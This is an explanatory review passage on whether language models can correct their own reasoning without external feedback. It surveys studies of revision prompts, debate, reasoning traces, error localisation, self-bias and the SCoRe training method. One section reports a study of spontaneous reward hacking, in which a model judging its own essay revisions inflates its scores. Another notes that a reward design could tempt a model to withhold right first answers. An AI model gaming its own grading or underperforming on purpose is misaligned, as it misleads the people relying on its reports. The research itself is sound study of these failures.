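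Even when the researchers used oracle labels so that the models revised only wrong answers, most of those answers stayed wrong. GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 less than one. In a manual analysis of 35 failed refinements in maths and code optimisation, the feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33 per cent of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. The model applied good feedback incorrectly in only 6 per cent.

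### Removing the oracle labels

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B on three benchmarks where earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, CommonSenseQA of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA of questions that require several facts, which the models had to answer from memory. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 GSM8K questions, 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions and 100 HotpotQA questions. The other models answered samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, and the same 100 from HotpotQA.

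| Model and benchmark | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
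| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Revision raised every score when oracle labels determined when to stop, but without the labels, no model finished above its starting score on any benchmark. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where revision raised the score by 14 points with the labels and lowered it by 34 without them. The wrong options in that test tend to look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards a different option.

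The wording of the request probably made the results worse. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one case, it correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When told to find problems, it reported a mistake in the calculation.

More neutral prompts did less harm to GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model. When asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, it got one fewer question right out of 200 on each benchmark than it had at first. Llama 2 lost many points with all three prompts tested. The 2023 results are therefore stronger evidence that revision failed to help than that it always does harm.

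### Debate and better first prompts

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and update their own. Huang and colleagues repeated a published version with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. They ran it on all of GSM8K, whereas the original experiment used 100 problems, and compared it with self-consistency using the same number of responses.

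| Responses used | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Debate did improve on a single response, which scored 76.7 per cent. But the second round of debate added nothing, while three more independent votes added almost three points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is another way to find the answer the samples agree on, and that critique contributes little. Comparing the methods by number of responses may even make debate look better than it is, because the model must also read the earlier responses to produce each later one.

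Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's largest gains, on a task where the model must write a text that includes all of 20 to 30 given words. The prompt for the first draft did not make this requirement clear, and it was stated only at the feedback stage. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44 to 67 per cent using seven calls. When Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, coverage was 81.8 per cent on the first call. Applying Self-Refine to these better drafts lowered it to 75.1 per cent.

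This does not refute the preference results. Huang and colleagues accept that revision may help with style or safety, since models can judge whether a reply is inappropriate more reliably than whether an argument is valid. A recent example is *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), in which models criticise and revise their replies against written principles. Judges preferred its replies to those of a rival procedure, Reflect-ICL, for all five models tested, even when both procedures had revised the reply. But for two of the models, the margin of error in that comparison included an even split. The method also generated about 1,400 tokens per reply, compared with about 240 for an ordinary reply.

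### Six benchmarks in 2026

Stav and colleagues returned to reasoning tasks with newer models and obtained much better results. They used SAT, BBEH, three word games and the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. For SAT and the games, they prompted the model once more to check its answer and either keep or replace it. For BBEH and HLE, the model first wrote a critique and then used it to answer again. The table shows the scores before and after revision, with asterisks marking improvements that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

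| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, % | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open answers, % | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice, % | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
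| HLE, % | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle, score | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37* | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28* | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman, score | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7* | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames, score | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29* | 1.89 → 2.07* |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of the increases were significant. "Gemini Pro" covers two models. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro during the experiment, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.

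The strongest evidence comes from SAT, where all five models improved significantly and revision removed about two thirds of their errors on average. The second prompt cast the model as a "strict, skeptical" verifier and told it to go through the formula clause by clause, a mechanical check that doesn't require understanding why the first answer was wrong.

The BBEH results are harder to interpret because only the revision prompt told the model that it could think step by step. For the first answer, Stav and colleagues told the model that it was "a precise short-answer engine" and asked for the exact word or number. They checked that the later prompts added no labels or facts about the task, but permission to reason can raise a score by itself. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the model work the problem out for the first time.

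The HLE prompts avoid this problem because they asked for step-by-step reasoning from the start. Only two of the five improvements on HLE were significant. The counts of changed answers also make the gains look less like error correction. Every model except Gemini Pro changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones, and each of those four corrected less than a fifth of its wrong answers. Scores rose only because so many answers were wrong to begin with. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, went from 13.5 to 20 per cent, but repeated revision at the same rates would take it no higher than about 22 per cent. With initial scores this low, many of the changes could come from guessing.

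### Checkable tasks and the Codenames failure

Stav and colleagues looked for a pattern in the gains across BBEH's 23 kinds of task. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to check an answer to each task and how much reasoning the task requires. Average gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The starting score had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so the pattern does not simply reflect how much room there was to improve.

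Time arithmetic, which the judges considered fairly easy to check, gained 12.7 points. Film recommendation, which they rated low on both scales, lost 4.3 points. Zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, gained the most, at 16.2 points. The judges rated these puzzles below average for ease of checking but gave them the highest score for reasoning. A first prompt demanding only an answer would also do the most harm on such a task, so the prompts may account for part of the 0.54.

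Within individual models, the correlation for ease of checking ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it was significant for only three of the five. The ratings came from two language model judges. They agreed closely, but their ratings of what is "easy to check" may not match what the tested models could check.

In the word games, answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong, and a model can always find another answer to try. In the version of Codenames used here, one copy of the model sees six words and gives a one-word clue meant to lead a second copy to three of them. The revision prompt told the first copy to keep its clue if it was good and replace it if it was weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7 per cent of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

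Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high replacement rate as a warning that the prompt needs changing, but the warning is imperfect. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85 per cent of its clues and improved, while Gemini Pro replaced 38 per cent and improved most. A high rate means the model rarely keeps its first clue, and the effect on the score depends on whether the new clues are better. Small changes in score may also be unrelated to revision. Mistral Large's Wordle score fell slightly even though its recorded revision rate was 0.0 per cent.

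The experiment does not compare revision with extra sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The baseline is a single answer generated with the randomness of the output set to zero, whereas a revised answer takes two or three calls. Stav and colleagues list self-consistency among the methods they did not test. Their results show that revision often improves on a single answer in these tasks. Given what Huang and colleagues found about debate, a vote among three independent answers might have done as well on the BBEH and HLE questions. For SAT, a fair comparison would be to generate several solutions and have the model check each one.

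### Small models with the answer in view

Small models can fail to explain their mistakes even when given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, logic and sports questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they showed it its reasoning, its wrong answer and the right answer, and asked it to write a hint of one to three sentences that did not give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint. A filter rejected hints that contained the answer, and masked the answer if the model failed three times to leave it out.

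Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, even though the models revised only their wrong answers and so could not spoil any right ones. In a simpler test, the researchers left out the hint and told the model only that its previous answer was wrong. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.45 points, over a somewhat smaller set of models and tasks. Some of that gain came from elimination, because the sports questions have two possible answers and a model told that one is wrong can give the other. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

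Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails with the true answer available is unlikely to succeed without it. This is plausible for models of this size, but the test also measures how well a model teaches, because it has to write a helpful hint without revealing the answer. A model might find its mistake and still explain it badly. On the final attempt, the model saw the question and the hint but not its earlier working, which an ordinary revision prompt would include. The gain is also a share of all questions, so a model that started with few errors could not have gained much even by correcting them all.

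### Describing the task before revising

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critique with a description of the task. In its method, Self-Thought, the model reads the question and its first answer, then writes a template listing the variables, the constraints and the general type of problem. It then solves the problem again with the template in its context. The idea is that a model that concentrates on its old answer will fix superficial errors without correcting a misunderstanding of the question.

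Self-Thought was tested on word sorting, chess positions with a mate in one move, two years of the AIME mathematics competition, and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. After one revision, GPT-4o mini's average accuracy rose from 30 to 54 per cent and GPT-4o's from 34 to 51. With Self-Refine-style prompts, GPT-4o mini's average fell to 25 per cent and GPT-4o's rose to 36. On word sorting, both models reached 100 per cent with Self-Thought and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

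Several features of the comparison favour the new method. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. One competing method took o3-mini from 87 per cent to zero on the Game of 24, which looks more like a failure to format answers as expected than bad judgement. Wan and colleagues report that Self-Thought matched or beat self-consistency voting. But they compared three or five votes with the same number of revision rounds, and each round takes two calls. Five rounds plus the first answer therefore take eleven calls, while five votes take five.

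It is also unclear how much the first answer contributes. A model could write the template from the question alone and then solve the problem, which would be planning rather than revision. Wan and colleagues tested three variants, but not this one. They found that shallower descriptions and plain summaries worked less well, so the extra step does not fully explain the improvement.

In a second version, Distil-Thought, smaller models receive a template written by GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.3 70B went from 28 to 62 per cent on average, and from 19 to 100 per cent on the Game of 24. This is not intrinsic self-correction, because the template came from another model. The researchers also drew it from cases in which GPT-4o mini had successfully corrected its answer, and they needed the true answers to identify those cases. Llama reached 44 per cent with templates it wrote itself. Qwen 2.5 7B went from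 11 to 22 per cent with its own templates, and nearly all of that gain came from word sorting.

### Revision inside a single answer

Many newer models already revise before they give an answer. Developers train these reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct solutions to problems that a program can check. The models learn to write a long reasoning trace first, which often contains remarks such as "Wait, let me check that". If these remarks reflect real corrections, the model runs a self-correction loop within one response.

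Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this happens. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked each point in a trace where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. The researchers counted everything after the first such point as reflection and compared each candidate answer with the next.

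More than 90 per cent of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check would have been more useful.

Those few points still matter for a model that is already accurate. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30 per cent fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent, which means it made about a quarter more mistakes.

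Training on reflective traces helps mainly by improving the first candidate answer. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data did not make the models better at correcting themselves. In two other models, reinforcement learning similarly raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but the contribution of reflection by at most 0.3 points.

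This method cannot detect a correction a model makes before it reaches an answer. If a model abandons a hopeless approach halfway and solves the problem another way, the solution counts as a correct first attempt. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes of approach in more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o identified the changes, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

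Only about 6.3 per cent of traces contained a change of approach, and those traces were generally less likely to end in a right answer. Changes did not become more common as training went on. The lower accuracy does not prove that changing approach does harm, because a model may do it mainly on problems it can't solve. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) supports that explanation. It cut traces at successive points, had the model finish from each one, and found that the answers often fluctuated widely on problems the model had got wrong.

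d'Aliberti and Ribeiro then prompted the reconsideration themselves. They ran the model a second time with the words "Wait, we need to reconsider" added, and separated out the fifth of cases in which the model had been most uncertain, judging by the probabilities it gave to each next word. Reconsideration under high uncertainty raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the maths problems and by less on the other tasks. They call this an extrinsic trigger, but no information about the right answer enters, so it is still a form of intrinsic self-correction. It is also the most favourable result for a second prompt among these studies of reasoning traces. The models were small, however, and even the best of them solved only about two thirds of the maths problems.

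It is still unclear whether a model reconsiders an answer better when it can see its earlier reasoning. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of picture-and-word puzzles called rebuses, tests this by restarting a model from a point of conflict in its reasoning, with or without the earlier reasoning. In some runs, the model also searches independently for other answers.

### What is left for a second prompt

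A model that checks its work while answering has fewer mistakes left to find when asked to revise, and it has often already checked and missed those that remain. In tests by Wan and colleagues, prompts in the style of Self-Refine lowered the average accuracy of two reasoning models, from 73 to 70 per cent for o3-mini and from 69 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 changed a wrong answer to a right one on 5 per cent of the puzzles and a right answer to a wrong one on 38 per cent. Self-Thought raised average accuracy by 5 points for o3-mini and 3 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 24 for GPT-4o mini and 17 for GPT-4o.

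The results of Stav and colleagues fit this pattern. Gemini Pro gained between 1 and 1.5 points on BBEH and HLE, less than most of the weaker models. Stav and colleagues suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning. High starting scores can explain the small gain on BBEH, where there was little room to improve, but not on HLE, where two thirds of its answers were wrong and revision still added only 1.2 points. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by switching one model's reasoning on and off and measuring how much the second prompt raises its score in each case.

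SAT is the exception. Gemini Pro started at 97 per cent there, and the second prompt corrected all the remaining errors without introducing new ones. Even a model that reasons at length can benefit from reviewing its answer when the prompt gives it a specific check to perform.

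## Why models miss their own mistakes

To correct a mistake, a model must detect that its answer is wrong, find the faulty step, and repair it. If it detects 70 per cent of its wrong answers, finds the faulty step in 60 per cent of those, and repairs 40 per cent of the steps it finds, it corrects only about 17 per cent of its mistakes. The overall repair rate does not show which ability is weak, so researchers test them separately, for example by telling the model where the error is and checking whether it can fix it.

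### Finding the faulty step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could find the first mistake in 2,186 worked solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five, human annotators marked the first wrong step and almost always agreed with each other. The best model, GPT-4, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in 53 per cent of cases, and PaLM 2 did so in at most 25 per cent. Only PaLM 2 was checking its own work, so the test mostly measures how well models find errors in general.

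The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error. The harness kept the steps before the error, had the model write a different version of the faulty step, and let it continue from there. This corrected between 18 and 44 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when the harness went back to a random step. Knowing the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The method also spoiled up to 11 per cent of right answers, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still end correctly. At these rates, on a task of tracking shuffled objects, the method would lower overall accuracy if the model already got more than about 87 per cent of answers right.

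Errors are hard to locate partly because they show up late. If a model copies a price of 15 as 51 in step two, every later calculation may be consistent with it until an absurd total appears in step six. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that a checker reading the steps in order may therefore reject a later step than the one that introduced the error. If the model starts again from step six, it keeps the wrong price. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of four models examined three other models' solutions to competition maths problems. The most common failure of self-monitoring was reasoning at length from a false premise without ever correcting it, which almost always ruined the solution. But finding an error does not prove that the answer is wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that reasoning models did not use most of their wrong steps to reach the final answer.

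*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models failed to locate errors in students' solutions even when shown a correct one. The strongest models of 2026 do much better on other models' work. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used GPT-6 Astra to locate 3,197 errors in failed solutions by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Another OpenAI model audited 48 of them and confirmed 42. The study did not test whether GPT-6 Astra can find its own errors, and the audit relied on a model's judgement.

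The same experiment shows that finding the error is not always enough. For errors that the two models tended to repeat, restarting just before the faulty step led to a correct answer in 6 per cent of cases. Supplying the corrected step raised this to 11 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, the correction raised Qwen's success rate from 17 to 41 per cent and DeepSeek's from 5 to 27 per cent, although these figures come from only 41 and 22 cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it added less than 4 percentage points for either model. Li and colleagues attribute this to difficulties later in the solution.

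*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on their own errors. In its method, Thought-ICS, the model writes one numbered step at a time. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first faulty step, and the harness restarts it from the step before. Across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, the text kept after these restarts was free of errors 60 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 45 per cent when the model had written its reasoning as continuous text. A restart from error-free text was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer.

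These figures depend on three stronger models as judges, which all chose the same step only 51 per cent of the time. A model could also score well by always naming an early step, but the larger models' choices clustered around the step the judges had chosen. In this part of the experiment, the models received oracle labels marking which answers were wrong, so they did not have to notice the errors themselves.

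### The same error in the user's text and the model's own

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" is

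blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text)/(accuracy with the error in the user's text)

Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent, meaning the models were only about a third as likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared in their own text as when it appeared elsewhere. The table shows their average accuracy on three sets of questions, with and without a single word added after the error.

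| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own reply, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training. The word gives no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how many correct answers the word would cause models to change.

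Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. A typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. On school maths, its accuracy with errors in its own text rose from 2 to 36 per cent, but its accuracy with errors in the user's text fell from 65 to 56 per cent. Part of the reduction therefore came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors.

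Changing the model's internal activations also produced evidence of unused ability. Tsui measured how the activations differed when an error was in the user's text rather than the model's own, then shifted them towards the pattern for the user's text while the model was processing its own. Llama's accuracy on the school maths errors rose from 2 to 31 per cent, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

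The blind spot is much less informative about a model's natural mistakes, because planted errors may be ones it would never make. Tsui moved errors that small models had made themselves into the user's message, and the models corrected only 4 to 11 per cent of them. They demonstrably knew how to correct those errors. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or a different prompt might have helped.

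Results from Li and colleagues favour a different prompt, at least for larger models. They turned each faulty step into a short, separate question. For 84 per cent of the errors, the model that had made the mistake answered correctly at least three times out of four. It could usually do the calculation or deduction it had got wrong once someone else had found and isolated the error. Small models may need more than a different prompt. In the experiment by Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, where small models saw the right answer and wrote themselves a hint, reasoning models gained no more than ordinary ones. Training them to reason at length did not make them better at explaining their mistakes.

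### Overrating its own revisions

A model that grades its own drafts can also mistake a change for an improvement. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate, write texts with required words and solve maths problems, then criticise and revise their work for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the earlier version only if the model scored it higher. Translations started at 0 and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to a minimum of −25.

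If ŝᵢ is the model's score for output i and sᵢ is its true score, the error is xᵢ = ŝᵢ − sᵢ. The first measure of bias is the average error:

bias = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

A positive value means that the model overrates its work. The second, distance skewness, measures how lopsided the errors are:

skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|

with both sums taken over all pairs of outputs. It is 0 if the errors are spread evenly around zero and 1 if the model overrates every output by the same amount.

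For most translations, Xu and colleagues estimated the true score with a program that compares each one with a reference translation. They also had a graduate student grade 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision.

| Model | Bias at first | After ten rounds | Skewness at first | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
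| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The human scores for the translations did not measurably improve. In one case, the source described mice that had recovered from diabetes, but GPT-4 wrote that healthy rats had developed it. Over two revisions it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but left the meaning wrong. The score it gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after. According to an automatic measure, the revisions did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, but they did not make them more accurate.

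Some of the growth in bias would occur even if the model had no preference for its own work. Suppose a judge's errors are random and average zero. If it keeps the higher-scoring of two equally good translations, it will tend to keep the one it overrates. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, it overrates the winner by 0.56σ on average, and the highest-scoring of 32 by about 2.07σ. Xu and colleagues observed this kind of growth without any revision when Llama 2 7B chose the best of its own translations. Its bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Selection cannot explain the bias of 8.8, because with one candidate there was nothing to select.

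A model that overrates its own output may overrate everyone's, so overrating alone doesn't show self-preference. To test for self-preference, the researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After paraphrasing, all three models' bias increased, mainly because the translations got worse while the models rated them higher. This suggests that models favour their own style.

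The models' translations improved steadily over the rounds when a separate program with access to the reference translation marked the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply corrections. Like PaLM 2 in the puzzle experiment, the models could fix errors once the errors had been located for them.

### One model as author and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied score inflation in a loop that kept every revision, so selecting among revisions could not have caused it. The study used 23 personal essays for college applications. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three human annotators graded each version with the same guide as the model, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

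With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stopped rising and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human scores for its later essays rose too.

A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded the essays without access to the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. A general bias toward GPT-3.5's style therefore can't explain the inflation, because this copy would have had the same bias.

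The researchers also varied how many previous rounds each copy could see. When author and judge both saw one round, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The total amount of text cannot explain this, since the unequal versions contained more text than the version in which both saw one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the grading guide in the same way, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly or pair two different models.

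Scores can also inflate without shared history. In the translation experiment, the models saw only the latest version and its feedback, and their bias still grew. Removing the history from the judge's context is an easy precaution, but the judge can still be wrong for other reasons.

### Giving up right answers

A model can also be too ready to change correct answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition maths problems. They then told it that "there might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error. Accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent, because the model repaired about 10 per cent of its wrong answers but spoiled 30 per cent of its right ones. The message was the same for every solution, so it didn't indicate which ones were wrong. With a Self-Refine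 prompt, accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

Stav and colleagues list this "answer wavering" among the known risks of revision. It is less of a problem on SAT, where none of their five models changed more than 2.1 per cent of all answers from right to wrong.

Samanta and colleagues tested a model that had to decide for itself whether its answers were wrong. A single check flagged 68 per cent of wrong answers but also 33 per cent of right ones. After checking and revising, the model had corrected 6.2 per cent of its wrong answers and made 10.9 per cent of its right ones wrong. At those rates, the process would help only a model that started below about 36 per cent accuracy. Using nine checks did not solve the problem. When one objection was enough to trigger a revision, the model made 21.4 per cent of its right answers wrong. When all nine checks had to object, that figure was 6.0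 per cent, but the model corrected only 3.5 per cent of its wrong answers.

In later rounds, the models became worse at recognising right answers. Some of this may be a selection effect, because the right answers still in the loop are often ones the model has already doubted. Damage was highest when the check reported an error but the model could not find a faulty step, and when the loop ran out of rounds. Returning to the first answer in both cases turned the average loss into a gain. This rule needs no labels when it runs, but the researchers had used labels to find where the damage occurred.

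A model with little evidence about whether its answer is right can both overrate the answer and waver on it, though the two seem contradictory. It gives a generous score when asked to rate the answer, and changes the answer when given a hint of an error. To avoid both, the model has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Training a model to revise

Kumar and colleagues developed a training method called SCoRe to teach models to correct their own mistakes. They first tried ordinary training on examples in which Gemini had corrected a wrong answer, but it remained as prone as before to changing right answers to wrong ones. When they added examples in which the first and second answers were both right, the model almost stopped changing its answers. Examples collected from the original model also became less relevant as training changed the mistakes it made.

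Simple reinforcement learning had a similar problem. A model can get the full reward by giving its best first answer and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe trains in two stages to avoid this.

In the first stage, the model answers each problem twice and earns a reward if the second answer is right. A penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's, so the model can earn more reward only by improving its second answers.

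In the second stage, the first and second answers earn rewards r₁ and r₂, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The total rewards, leaving out a small penalty for drifting from the original model, are as follows.

| First answer → second answer | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
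| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 + α |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 1 − α |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, correcting a wrong answer earns the same total as spoiling a right one. The bonus makes correcting earn more, but if α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one also earns more than two right answers. The model might then gain by withholding a right answer on its first attempt. The maths results show no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0 per cent both with and without the bonus.

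After training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 60.0 per cent on its first answers to 64.4 per cent on its second. It corrected about 14.5 per cent of its wrong answers, up from about 10 per cent before training, and changed about 2 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30 per cent. The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. On programming problems, one revision raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score from 52.4 to 64.6 per cent after training, compared with a rise from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent before training.

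Both stages contributed to the gain in the maths test, where revision added 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained only to give a good first answer lost 2.4 points when it revised. SCoRe also did better than extra sampling. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while splitting the same budget evenly between first answers and their revisions raised it by 10.5.

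The model received no external feedback during these tests, but it had received a great deal in training, when a program compared every maths answer with the true one and ran tests on every piece of code. SCoRe therefore shows that a model can be trained to revise its answers to new, similar problems without feedback, if its developers have problems with known answers to train it on. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so the results do not show whether a second would help.

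Later training methods also depend on external feedback about whether an answer is correct. Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly improved a model's first answer and did little to improve its later corrections, which is the outcome SCoRe's first stage is meant to prevent. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tries to make correction more precise by having the model identify the step where its reasoning first went wrong. The prompt includes a warning not to confuse that step with the one where the failure becomes visible. It also includes the information that the final answer is incorrect, so the model has to locate the error but does not have to notice that there is one.

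## Reflecting on a failed attempt and trying again

An agent that fails at a task in a simulated house or web shop can often start again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such an agent does better on its next attempt if it first writes a reflection on its failure.

### The Reflexion loop

Reflexion has an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The same language model can fill all three roles, although the evaluator may also be a simple rule.

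1. The actor attempts the task, which produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. The evaluator gives the trajectory a score rₜ. If the score means success, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The harness adds the reflection to a stored list and keeps only the latest one to three.
5. The harness resets the environment, and the actor tries again with the stored reflections in its context.

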